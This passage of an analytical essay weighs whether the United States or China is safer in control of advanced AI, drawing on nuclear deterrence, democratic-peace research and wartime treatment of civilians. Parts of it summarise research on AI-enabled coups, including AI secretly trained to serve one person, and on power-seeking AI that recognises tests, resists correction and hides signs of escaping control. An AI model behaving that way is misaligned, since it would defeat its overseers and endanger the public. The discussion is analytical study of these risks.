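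The claim that deterrence would be less stable in South Asia is more relevant to risk. Its supporters say that missiles between neighbours arrive within minutes, whereas the superpowers had half an hour to check a warning. Gusterson points out that the half hour applied to land-based missiles fired between continents, not to those on submarines off an enemy's coast. Once missiles became accurate and carried several warheads, some analysts also feared that each superpower would have to launch at the first sign of attack or lose its weapons. The Cold War was less stable than it looks in hindsight, though this doesn't make South Asia safe.

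Westerners also doubt that poorer countries have the technical skill to look after nuclear weapons. Gusterson replies that the American safety record is not reassuring. In 1961, for instance, a US bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs.

Finally, Gusterson disputes the belief that only mature democracies have the political self-control to own nuclear weapons. In a 2017 talk at Harvard, published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, he pointed out that an American president can order a nuclear strike alone. Richard Nixon once boasted to congressmen that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later millions of people would be dead. Gusterson added that Britain, France and the United States held no public or legislative debate before deciding to build the bomb. He concluded that since any country can end up with an irrational leader, the only safe course is to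 abolish the weapons.

This is Gusterson's best argument, because it shows that a generally democratic state can still leave its most dangerous decision to one person. The same may happen with AI. Before relying on a democracy's restraints, an outsider should ask who would have to agree to a particular use of the technology and whether they could refuse. But Gusterson overreaches when he tells his students that the United States is not really a democracy. Presidents still have to win elections, and Congress could try to change the rule that gives them sole launch authority.

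His criticism also applies less neatly to regime type than to the divide between the West and poorer countries. The 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear states, including the Soviet Union and China, but left out India, a democracy. American officials emphasised India's political system only later. In 2005 the Bush administration agreed to cooperate with India on nuclear energy, and a senior diplomat openly defended special treatment for law-abiding democracies. Peace Science Digest's *What does Masculinity and East/West thinking have to do with Nuclear Weapons?* summarises research by Runa Das on how the United States and India spoke of each other in these years. Both presented themselves as responsible powers, and India cited its own democracy when it described Pakistan as the irresponsible one. States usually have something to gain from calling themselves trustworthy, which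 is a reason to check the claim but not to think it false. McInerney, in *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, takes a similar position on AI, criticising the language of a US-China arms race without defending the policies behind it.

### The view from neither country

Most people live in neither the United States nor China, and Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that they have little say over AI. If one of the two governments will control the most powerful systems, it is not obvious that a Kenyan or a Canadian should want it to be the American one. The US constitution gives foreigners abroad little protection, and the wealth from advanced AI might go first to American citizens and shareholders.

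People who favour the United States reply that American voters can change their government every four years, so a bad policy towards foreigners has a better chance of ending. They also point to Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has detained Uyghurs on a vast scale. This is a strong reply because the detentions are evidence of how rulers treat people who cannot fight back, and foreigners under a dominant China would also have no vote and no means of resistance. A critic of Washington can answer that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay and civilians under American bombing were in that position too.

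Some people accept that China has been less warlike than the United States in recent decades but still want the United States to lead in AI. They most fear a permanent worldwide dictatorship, and they think China is more likely to create one. Others hope that China would share the gains from AI more equally, since its leaders speak of "common prosperity" and have curbed some billionaires. But Xi has also warned against what he calls welfarism, and there is little reason to expect China to be more generous to foreigners than to its own workers.

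Governments usually face a narrower choice than whether the United States or China will control a technology. An export control, for example, might determine whether China matches an American system three months later or a year later. An outsider can prefer American to Chinese control and still doubt that a few more months of American lead are worth a more hostile race.

Opinion polls show that people's fears of other countries do not closely follow political system. Between January and April 2025, the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 24 countries outside the United States which country posed the greatest threat to their own. In Canada, 59% named the United States, although 55% also named it as their most important ally. China was the most common answer in Japan and Australia. Unease about American power predates Donald Trump's presidency. In 2013, WIN/Gallup International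 asked more than 60,000 people in 65 countries which country was the greatest threat to world peace, and 24% chose the United States, while 6% chose China.

These answers fit the realist idea that people fear strong countries that are close to them or active in their region. Pew surveyed Canadians while Trump was threatening their country with tariffs and annexation. But polls measure fear, which depends on recent news as well as actual danger, and neither survey included a question about what a country would do with much more power than it has now.

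### Restraint or weakness

The main reply to the arguments above is that China may have behaved well abroad because it was too weak to do otherwise. A government that crushes opposition at home has shown that it will use force against people who obstruct it, and it may treat foreigners the same way once it is strong enough. Amin's career fits this reading as well as it fits Waltz's. He murdered Ugandans, who at the time could not remove him, but was cautious towards Britain, which could have.

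China's decades without a major war do little to show whether it is restrained by conviction or by weakness, because either would make peace likely. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a state restrained by conviction has a 95% chance of avoiding a major war over some period, and a weak but ambitious state has a 90% chance. After a peaceful period, the probability of conviction rises only from 50% to about 51% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90)).

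Cases in which the state was already strong enough to act are more informative. If a state restrained by conviction would leave a weaker neighbour alone 80% of the time, and an ambitious state would do so only 30% of the time, one case of leaving a neighbour alone raises the probability that a state is restrained by conviction from 50% to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.30), or about 73%. China's dealings with Vietnam are a useful test because Vietnam is much weaker and has no ally bound to defend it. China invaded Vietnam in 1979. It has not invaded again as its advantage has grown over the decades, but it has used coast guard ships and artificial islands to press its claims at sea. This record is some evidence that China is restrained about war, but weaker evidence that it is restrained about coercion.

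From 1945 to 1949 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, and it did not use them to conquer or disarm the Soviet Union. Defenders of democracy can fairly count this as restraint, but the example is imperfect because the American arsenal was small at first and the public was tired of war. Waltz thinks nuclear threats may have helped President Truman get Soviet troops out of Azerbaijan in 1946. After the Soviet collapse in 1991, the United States again had no equal, and its readiness to use force in those years is part of what alarms its critics.

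For AI, the most useful evidence would come from areas where a state leads. A trailing state gains from limits that slow the leader down, so Chinese support for such limits may reflect weakness. If China led in some dangerous capability and accepted inspections of it, weakness would not explain that decision well. The same test applies to the United States, which leads in most areas of AI and so can be tested in more of them.

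## The case that the main danger is the same in every state

People who argue for or against trusting democracies usually assume that a democracy would stay democratic after building very powerful AI, and that its government would control the AI. Some writers doubt both assumptions, and think that concentration of power or loss of control over AI could matter more than which state builds it.

### How a few people could take over a democracy

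Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the danger from insiders in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report for the research institute Forethought. Coups today take two main forms. In a military coup, officers use their troops to replace the government. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on their power one by one, by filling the courts and legislature with loyalists and changing the law. Venezuela, a long-standing democracy, became an authoritarian state this way. Davidson said in an interview, *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), that mature democracies have resisted military coups well but look less secure against executive ones.

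Either kind of coup needs many people to cooperate, or at least not to resist. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so they back whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture the radio station and announce that the army is already behind them. Some call the senior officers to a meeting, declare that everyone present supports the coup and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of an army can win this way if the rest do not know what their colleagues think. But the plotters then have to run the country, and Davidson mentions a case in Ghana in which discontent was so widespread that the military rulers eventually handed power back.

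Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could make such cooperation unnecessary. The most direct is to give one leader the openly obedient machines that Aschenbrenner fears in a dictatorship. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their comrades to refuse illegal orders, so a president who attempted a coup could expect little help from them. Davidson thinks current law might allow the army to programme military robots to follow only the commander-in-chief. With such robots, the president would also have less need of an ideology or a plausible excuse, which leaders now use to keep their human supporters loyal.

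The loyalty could also be secret. Someone who helps build an AI system might train it to serve them while it appears to serve its official users. Once the armed forces had adopted the system, that person could use it in a crisis. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, suggested that this would work only if nearly all the systems shared the loyalty. Davidson replied that 10% might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Engineers might well program military robots to do nothing when they receive conflicting orders, as a precaution, and this inaction would help the plotters.

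Exclusive access to the best AI could be enough for a coup, even without robots. A leader attempting an executive coup faces a long contest with judges, legislators and rival politicians, and could out-plan them at each stage if they had only weaker systems. An AI company's executives might do the same, since they have their newest models before anyone else. *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, makes the milder point that AI companies profit from contests over AI whichever side is ahead. It adds that democracies can resist with antitrust law, human rights protections and public alternatives to corporate AI.

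A wider reply is that democracies start with more barriers to a coup. Plotters in Washington would have to get past courts, Congress, the states, an opposition party and the press, any of which might notice the plan before the army had automated much of its work. Congress could also require military AI to refuse illegal orders and prevent any one office from controlling all of it. In China, the army already answers to the Communist Party, so a leader who wanted personal command of a robot army would mainly have to overcome rivals within the party. V-Dem's measure of American legislative constraints has fallen sharply, so the American barriers can't be taken for granted, but they still make an unchecked ruler less likely in the United States. Davidson's argument therefore leaves democratic control with a smaller advantage, the size of which depends largely on whether democracies write rules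 for automated forces before they buy them.

### Why winning the race might gain nothing

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, attacked Amodei's proposed entente of democracies in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). His argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. He expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He calls the contest a "suicide race" rather than an arms race because he thinks both sides lose if either one builds AGI, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He also argues that if Western countries hurry, China will too, and both will neglect safety.

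Tegmark's argument depends on his expectation about control. He supports it by arguing that companies mostly train their models not to say harmful things, and that this training reveals little about what the models would do with more freedom. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He argues that a company with a secret plan would have good reason to share it, because if it lost the race, it would much prefer a rival's AI to be under control.

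Tegmark wants countries to develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific tasks, instead of racing to build AGI. They would hold back AGI until its makers can quantify its safety. Regulators already expect this of jet engines, whose chance of failing in any given hour must be below 0.0001%. The proposal would reduce the danger of losing control of AI but would not prevent a coup. Plotters would need obedient weapons, and Tegmark counts present military AI as tool AI because commanders want to keep control of it.

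Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, avoid having to estimate how likely a loss of control is. They borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race, and argue that these already make a race too dangerous. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, which means that it could defeat even a rival's nuclear deterrent.
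2. Governments understand this and care most about their own survival.
3. A nuclear-armed rival that saw its deterrent about to fail would therefore have reason to attack the project before it was finished.
4. If the project survived, its makers might lose control of a system that could overwhelm any army, including their own. The sudden progress needed for a decisive advantage would also leave them little time to learn how to control it.
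5. If they kept control, the few people in charge would be as dominant over their fellow citizens as over foreigners.
6. Well-informed governments should therefore prefer to hold back together.

The third step in the argument is that a wide lead would not give the leader time for caution. According to Katzke and Futerman, the leader could avoid provoking an attack in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would do, but then they would not be racing. The leader might hide its progress, which is difficult with huge data centres and determined spies. Or its rivals might be close enough to hope to win, but then the leader has no time to spare.

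Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a rival would attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either power bombing a nuclear-armed state over apparently harmless computing. But Rendall and coauthors point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

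Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma. Each government prefers that both hold back, but would race if it expected the other to. Their illustrative payoffs to one government are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even far from perfect inspections could keep both sides out of a race.

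That result depends on the low value the model assigns to racing alone. A government that expected to control superintelligence might value sole possession of it at 12 instead of 2. It would then do better by racing, whatever its rival did, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. The model shows what follows from a view about the dangers, but it gives someone who thinks the dangers are small no reason to change their mind.

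The argument also treats a state as one decision-maker. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a loss to the state, but the leader who ended up with the power might see it as a gain. Regime type therefore matters, because people in a democracy have more ways to stop a gamble that would leave them worse off.

A rational government might also race while fearing the result. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. Going ahead then looks less risky, but an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse the choice. So would a belief that losing control is much worse than China building the system. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic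 test would destroy the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to take that chance. Someone in a third country might similarly consider Chinese domination much less bad than human extinction, and want the United States to wait.

Rendall and colleagues argue that control might fail partly because developers reward an AI system for what it does without knowing why it does it. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, and tests may not reveal which goal a system has, because frontier systems can often recognise a test. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, and a system can't achieve its goal once people switch it off. A very capable system with slightly wrong goals would therefore have reason to gain power and resist correction, even without any hostility to people.

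A race would make this worse by taking time and staff away from safety research and making it harder for the two countries to cooperate. It would also give the least cautious competitor the most influence over when to proceed. Rendall and colleagues accept that nobody knows whether superintelligence would turn against human interests, but they think the danger is serious enough to act on. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or more.

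They also doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. If they are right, American talk of a race could lead China to start racing. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower* argues that an American company might reach AGI a year or two before China, but other countries would then know it was possible and could copy or steal much of the method. Unless the winner used its short lead to change something permanently, it would soon be in another race.

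### Would a party that fears losing power stop sooner?

Some people even suggest that China might be safer if the main danger is AI that nobody controls. They rely on an interview that Victor Shih, a specialist in Chinese politics, gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025. Shih described a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science and technology and sits on the Communist Party's seven-man top committee. Ding said that China should not go all out in AI without knowing where the brakes were. According to Shih, the party is afraid that someone, perhaps one of its own members, will use AI to take its power. He expects the party to place people in government agencies and companies who have the authority to stop an AI system, and he is almost certain that the AI company DeepSeek already has some.

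On this argument, a ruling party obsessed with keeping power would treat an uncontrolled AI as a rival and shut it down, while an American government might hesitate to interfere with a private company until a leak caused a public outcry. The argument implies that the more one believes the party is driven by power, the more one should trust it to shut down such an AI.

Even people drawn to the argument have doubts. An official inside a Chinese company might ignore a fault to avoid being seen as a troublemaker, especially during a race. An employee could warn superiors but would risk punishment for warning the public, so fixing the fault would depend on whether the superiors listened. A sufficiently capable AI might also be impossible to stop.

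Shih's evidence is also about censorship rather than loss of control. When Patel asked what would make officials shut an AI system down, Shih gave the example of AI content about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, that spread faster than the censors could remove it. Censors can see such content, whereas an AI system that was escaping control might hide the signs. Shih also said that Xi wants to win in AI and that the government will spend heavily on it. The party's fear gives it a motive to stop some systems, but governments' responses to actual accidents are better evidence of what they would do. And the party's ability to stop AI systems would not protect anyone from its own use of AI.

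### Control and speed

If people can control superintelligence, the winner of a race gains something and it matters who wins. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* attributes much of the disagreement to whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter puts Amodei's estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, but guesses that he sees a 50–75% chance of lasting authoritarianism if nobody acts to prevent it. With odds like these, a race can look sensible. niplav (2024) was surprised to reach that conclusion in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, after running a model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The result is only as reliable as the guesses about control used in the model.

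Better control of AI systems would not remove the danger of a coup and might increase it, because the methods that stop an AI system from pursuing its own goals could also make it obey a dictator more reliably. A coup could also lead to a loss of control. According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them and could not easily have other people monitor it.

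Aschenbrenner would respond by using part of an American lead to work on safety. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would barely affect the American lead and might not reduce it at all. If so, the United States has little excuse for neglecting them. Rendall and colleagues reply that a lead helps only if the government wants to use it for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

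The speed of progress affects all these arguments. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* lists it among five unknowns, along with the difficulty of alignment, how widely capabilities spread, how much regulation slows development and how soon China catches up. Katzke and Futerman think only very fast progress is likely to give one state a decisive advantage. If progress were gradual, other states would see the advantage coming and could copy the technology or interfere. Gradual progress would also give engineers time to test control methods on weaker systems, and legislatures time to decide whom military robots should obey.

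If AI advances quickly and nobody can reliably control it, it would matter little which state built it first, and the best policy would be to avoid the race. If AI advances quickly and can be reliably controlled, the leading state's domestic checks would matter most at the same time as a small group had its best chance of overthrowing them. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* is less worried about a future with controlled AI, arguing that Xi would have no reason to put Uyghurs in camps if nobody could revolt. But rulers also persecute people for their beliefs, and a ruler who needed nobody's labour or consent would have less reason to treat anyone well.

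## War, civilians and weapons of mass destruction

Wars provide the longest record of how states treat people who cannot vote against them. Defenders of democracy often draw two claims from this record. The better known is the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely or never fight wars against one another. The bolder claim is that democracies fight less than other states, whoever the opponent is. The evidence for the democratic peace is much stronger, but that finding covers only wars between democracies, so it gives people in China or Iran no reason to expect that democracies will not attack them.

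### Peace among democracies

Doyle (1983), in *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs*, compared a list of liberal states with a list of international wars since 1817. To count as liberal, a state needed a market economy with private property, independence from foreign rule, legal rights for its citizens and an elected legislature with real power. It must have kept these institutions for at least three years. Liberal states had fought many wars against other kinds of state, but no two securely established liberal states had fought each other. The possible exceptions were marginal. Peru and Ecuador clashed within three years of becoming liberal. Lebanon seems to have sent a few jets into Israel at the start of the 1967 war but otherwise stayed out of the fighting.

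Doyle's explanation draws on Immanuel Kant. Citizens of a liberal state see another liberal government as the representative of free people, so they think it has a right to be left alone. Trade and travel then give both countries more to lose from war. Liberal states trust a dictatorship less because it does not represent its people. The beliefs that keep liberal states at peace with one another can therefore make them more willing to fight non-liberal ones. Doyle later restated the argument, describing liberal states as peaceful but also "prone at times to make war".

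Rosato (2003), in *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory*, accepts that democracies have seldom fought each other but suggests that American power, rather than democracy, kept the peace between them. He counted neighbouring pairs of democracies between 1950 and 1990 and found that 90% were in the Americas and Europe, where the United States was dominant and wanted peace.

Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that such a hidden cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs of states to explain the finding away. A factor present in 90% of democratic pairs, for example, would have to be present in fewer than 2% of the others. American dominance was probably more common than that among the other pairs, since the United States also had great influence over the dictatorships of Latin America.

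The method comes from the 1950s debate about smoking. Some sceptics proposed that a hidden trait made people both smoke and develop lung cancer. Statisticians answered that the trait would have to be about nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody could find one. By this test, Imai and Lo consider the democratic peace at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer. A single hidden cause would have to be very unusual to explain the pattern, although several could still act together. The result does not show why democracies keep the peace with each other.

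### Do democracies fight less?

Rosato argues that democracies are, on average, as likely to go to war as other states. He also found that liberal democracies, though few, took part in 66 of the 108 wars that states fought between 1815 and 1975 against colonies and peoples outside the recognised state system. Half of the 66 were fought to keep existing colonies, and half were against peoples who had been independent. For example, Britain invaded Afghanistan in 1838 to create a buffer against Russia, which had made no move to occupy Afghanistan.

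The count partly reflects opportunity, since Britain and France had the two largest overseas empires and states without one had few colonial wars to fight. Still, it is strong evidence that parliaments and newspapers did little to protect weak foreigners from conquest.

Rosato then tested whether elections deter democracies from reckless wars. If they do, democratic leaders should suffer more than autocrats for fighting badly. He compared what happened to both kinds of leaders at home after they lost a war, or after they fought one with at least one battle death for every 2,000 people in the country.

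| Leaders | Cases | Lost office | Exiled, jailed or killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who lost a war | 4 | 75% | 0% |
| Autocrats who lost a war | 89 | 35% | 29% |
| Democrats in costly wars | 15 | 27% | 7% |
| Autocrats in costly wars | 77 | 35% | 27% |

Four democratic leaders who lost wars are too few to support a conclusion, and one of them, Robert Menzies of Australia, retired in his seventies early in the Vietnam War. The figures for punishment are stronger evidence. Rosato infers that autocrats have at least as much reason to be careful as democratic leaders. Geddes and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from similar facts, arguing that a ruler who fears prison or death will gamble to stay in power. Both can be right, because a secure dictator has good reason to avoid a risky war, while one about to fall may have little left to lose.

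Voters often have little reason to object to a war. In 60% of the cases Rosato examined outside the two world wars, democracies lost fewer than one in 10,000 of their people. He also reviewed 30 wars fought by the most militarily active democracies and judged that in 15 of them the country faced no obvious threat to its territory or vital interests. The public supported or accepted 12 of those 15. The US Congress has not been much of an obstacle either. Presidents have taken military action abroad more than 200 times, and Congress declared war in only five of those cases. George H. W. Bush later wrote that he would have gone to war with Iraq in 1991 even if Congress had refused to approve it.

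In *Probabilistic Causality, Selection Bias, and the Logic of the Democratic Peace*, Slantchev, Alexandrova and Gartzke (2005) object that a restraint can make war less likely without preventing every war. They also accuse Rosato of ignoring selection bias. If leaders avoid wars that voters would oppose, most of the wars they do fight will be popular, so public support for 12 wars out of 15 might be a sign that the restraint was working. Rosato had partly anticipated this, answering that nobody had found many examples of wars avoided in this way, and that leaders who chose their wars so carefully should have fought fewer of them.

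In another reply, *No Rest for the Democratic Peace*, Kinsella (2005) objects that Rosato overlooks the theory's focus on pairs of states. This defends the theory but accepts that a democracy may behave quite differently towards an autocracy. In *Assessing the Dyadic Nature of the Democratic Peace*, Huth and co-authors found some support both for the claim about pairs and for the claim that democracies fight less in general. Once a crisis had begun, whether a democracy turned to violence depended mainly on whether its opponent was also a democracy. A state's own political system also seemed to affect whether a crisis arose at all. The claim that democracies fight less may therefore be partly true, but it is not strong enough to reassure people living under a foreign autocracy.

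### Personal rule and the case of China

Differences among autocracies may be more useful for a forecast about China. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks (2012) studied which dictatorships start military conflicts, using data from 1946 to 1999 that included threats and limited uses of force as well as wars. She sorted regimes by whether other insiders could hold the leader to account and whether the people at the top were civilians or soldiers. The Soviet Union after Stalin had a civilian leadership that could remove its chief, as it did with Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. A junta of officers ruled Argentina from 1976 to 1983. Nobody around Saddam Hussein in Iraq or Idi Amin in Uganda could safely object.

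Civilian authoritarian regimes with powerful insiders were no more belligerent overall than democracies, but juntas and one-man regimes started more conflicts. Weeks argues that party officials, like voters, tend to doubt that force is worthwhile and can punish a leader who wastes the country's strength on a bad war, while military officers are readier to believe that force works. The leader of a one-man regime faces no group with comparable power to punish him, and people who fight their way to that position are often unusually willing to use violence. Argentina's junta seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, and Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990.

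Her result for military regimes is open to doubt because armies may be more likely to take power in countries that already have dangerous neighbours. Some later research found that the link between military rule and starting conflicts disappears after accounting for threats to a country's territory, but the case against personal rule does not depend on that link.

After Mao Zedong's death in 1976, China had the kind of regime that Weeks found no more warlike than a democracy. Senior party figures shared power and expected their leaders to retire. Xi Jinping has weakened both customs. China abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022 with allies in nearly every top post. He has also removed many senior generals. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking officer in the army.

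If nobody in Beijing can now tell Xi that a war would be a mistake, the reassuring finding about party regimes no longer applies to China. However, he still rules through a large civilian party and has not started a war since he took power in 2012. China's history is mixed evidence. Mao sent troops into Korea in 1950 although many of his colleagues had doubts, which fits Weeks's account. But China invaded Vietnam in 1979 under Deng Xiaoping, when other senior leaders had more say.

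The same reasoning applies to a president between elections. Congress can punish a reckless president only if its members are willing to oppose one, and V-Dem's scores suggest this check has weakened. Weeks's work suggests looking at whether people close to the leader can refuse, which democracy alone does not guarantee.

### Foreign civilians and a government's own people

Alexander Downes's *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008) studied wars between states since 1816 and found that democracies were no less likely than autocracies to attack civilians deliberately. In long wars of attrition, they were, if anything, more likely to do so. Downes argues that governments attack civilians mainly when they want to annex land whose inhabitants they see as a threat, or when they become desperate to win a war with heavy losses and to save their own soldiers. Elections can strengthen the second motive,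 because voters blame their leaders when soldiers die, while foreign civilians have no vote.

Two of his examples are British. During the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, British troops burned farms and moved the inhabitants into camps, where about 28,000 Boers, most of them children, and many thousands of black Africans died. In the First World War, Britain's naval blockade cut Germany off from imported food. Democracies also bombed civilians in the Second World War. Franklin Roosevelt had condemned the bombing of cities as shocking to humanity, yet in March 1945 American bombers burned down much of Tokyo in one night and killed perhaps 100,000 people. Rosato notes that Americans never mounted any lasting protest against such raids.

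Robot weapons could put fewer of a democracy's soldiers in danger. The democracy would then have less reason to destroy a city to save them, but its voters would also have less reason to oppose the war.

Regime type makes a much clearer difference to killing at home. The governments that killed the most of their own people in the twentieth century, including those of Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot, were dictatorships. So was the Nazi government, which murdered Jews in Germany and across occupied Europe. In a 2003 study, the political scientist Barbara Harff examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. After allowing for other causes, she found that these crises were about three and a half times as likely to lead to genocide or political mass murder under autocracies as under democracies. Because all the countries she compared were already in serious trouble,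 the fact that many democracies are peaceful and wealthy cannot entirely explain the difference.

Democracies have given the least protection to people without a vote. In California, the native population fell from about 150,000 to 30,000 in the 25 years after the United States took over in the 1840s. Disease and hunger caused many of these deaths, but settlers and militias also killed thousands of people, and the elected state government paid for some of the expeditions. Colonial wars followed a similar pattern. Elections make leaders care about voters, while people who can't vote have to rely on courts, publicity or the voters' consciences.

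A citizen choosing between two possible rulers therefore has a strong reason to prefer a democracy. So does a foreigner who expects one of the two countries to govern the world, provided that country lets foreigners vote. Downes's evidence suggests that the difference is much smaller for a foreigner who expects only to be on the other side of a war.

### Nuclear weapons and public opinion

The United States, a democracy, is the only state to have used nuclear weapons in war. The bombs it dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of that year. It was then the only country with nuclear weapons and was fighting a war that had already killed tens of millions. Hitler would very likely have used them in the same position. The United States later chose not to use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, although it won neither war.

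American support for the 1945 atomic bombings of Japan appears to have fallen, but poll results depend on the choices offered. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017), 85% approved of the bombings in August 1945, but by 2015 only 46% thought they had been right. War on the Rocks describes another 2015 poll in which 28.5% would have dropped both bombs, 31.6% would have demonstrated the weapon to Japan first and 14.4% would not have used it at all.

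Neither poll made people weigh Japanese lives against American ones. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, therefore gave a representative sample of Americans a mock news story in which Iran, under American sanctions, attacks a US warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 Americans, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to try to force a surrender. Some people read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others read that it would kill 2 million.

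About 60% approved of the nuclear strike in both cases. Sagan told an audience that it was politically very significant "that people didn't drop off, even at killing two million people" (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). An even larger share accepted a conventional bombing raid that would kill 100,000 civilians to frighten Iran into giving up. Most supporters of the nuclear strike said that ordinary Iranians were partly responsible because they had not overthrown their government, even though they had no power to remove it.

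Sagan and Valentino think their survey understates the danger because participants were not angry or afraid, as they might be in a war. Other surveys give a less bleak picture. *Kettles of Hawks*, by Dill, Sagan and Valentino, surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel and found that support for a nuclear strike fell as the number of civilian deaths rose. It also found that a preference for compatriots and a desire for retribution help explain who supports a strike. Lauren Sukin and co-authors likewise found that public views about nuclear weapons depend on the circumstances.

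Russians do not seem more eager than Americans to use nuclear weapons. In an experiment about a war with NATO in the Baltics, *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud* (Smetana and Onderco, 2023) found that Russians were significantly more averse to a nuclear strike than to an equivalent conventional one. A follow-up study, summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, found that their views stayed much the same after the invasion of Ukraine. In a poll that Dina Smeltz reports, 69% of Russians said a tactical nuclear strike in Ukraine would never be justified, 23% said it would be justified only if the other side used nuclear weapons first, and 3% said it would be justified. These results do not show that Russians are more reluctant than Americans, because the questions described different wars and people in a dictatorship may hesitate to give a pollster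 their real opinion.

Ordinary Russians also have little influence over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia.Post's *The Use of Nuclear Weapons No Longer Seems Unthinkable in Russia* (2024) cautions that the authorities do not act on public opinion. Western leaders may pay more attention to it. *Atomic Responsiveness*, an experiment with British members of parliament and with American and British officials, found that information about public opinion can make them either more or less willing to use nuclear weapons. An angry public might therefore push a democratic leader towards a strike. Democracies' restraint since 1945 probably owes more to fear of retaliation and to the views of leaders and advisers than to voters' concern for foreign civilians.

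The long period without nuclear use also says less about regime type than one might hope. Between 1946 and 2025, democracies held nuclear weapons for roughly 300 country-years, counting each year that each country had them. Autocracies held them for roughly 160, leaving out Pakistan, which has been hard to classify. Neither group used them. When an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, a common rule of thumb says that its true chance per trial is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence:

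- Democracies: 3 ÷ 300 = 1% per country-year
- Autocracies: 3 ÷ 160 = about 1.9% per country-year

The record is therefore consistent with democracies being much safer, much more dangerous or the same. The calculation also overstates how much the record can show, because it treats the years as independent. The same American and Soviet leaders faced each other year after year, and a single mistake in 1962 could have changed the count for both groups.

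### Biological and chemical weapons

Democracies have a better record on biological weapons. The United States began making them during the Second World War and had a large and advanced programme by the late 1960s. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced them without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and the military then destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, and then greatly expanded its own programme.

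Much of the Soviet work on biological weapons took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. The whole programme had tens of thousands of people working on weapons, including anthrax, plague and smallpox. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and even after the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, Western governments lacked proof that Moscow would accept. They learned how large the programme was after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

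Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons comes close to the most useful kind of evidence for judging restraint, since the United States gave up a dangerous capability in which it was strong. But it lost little by doing so. American nuclear weapons already deterred any attack that biological weapons could deter, and officials feared that biological weapons would spread to poorer states that could not afford a nuclear bomb. Public pressure also helped. Scientists campaigned against the programme, and Congress and the press had taken an interest after thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah in 1968.

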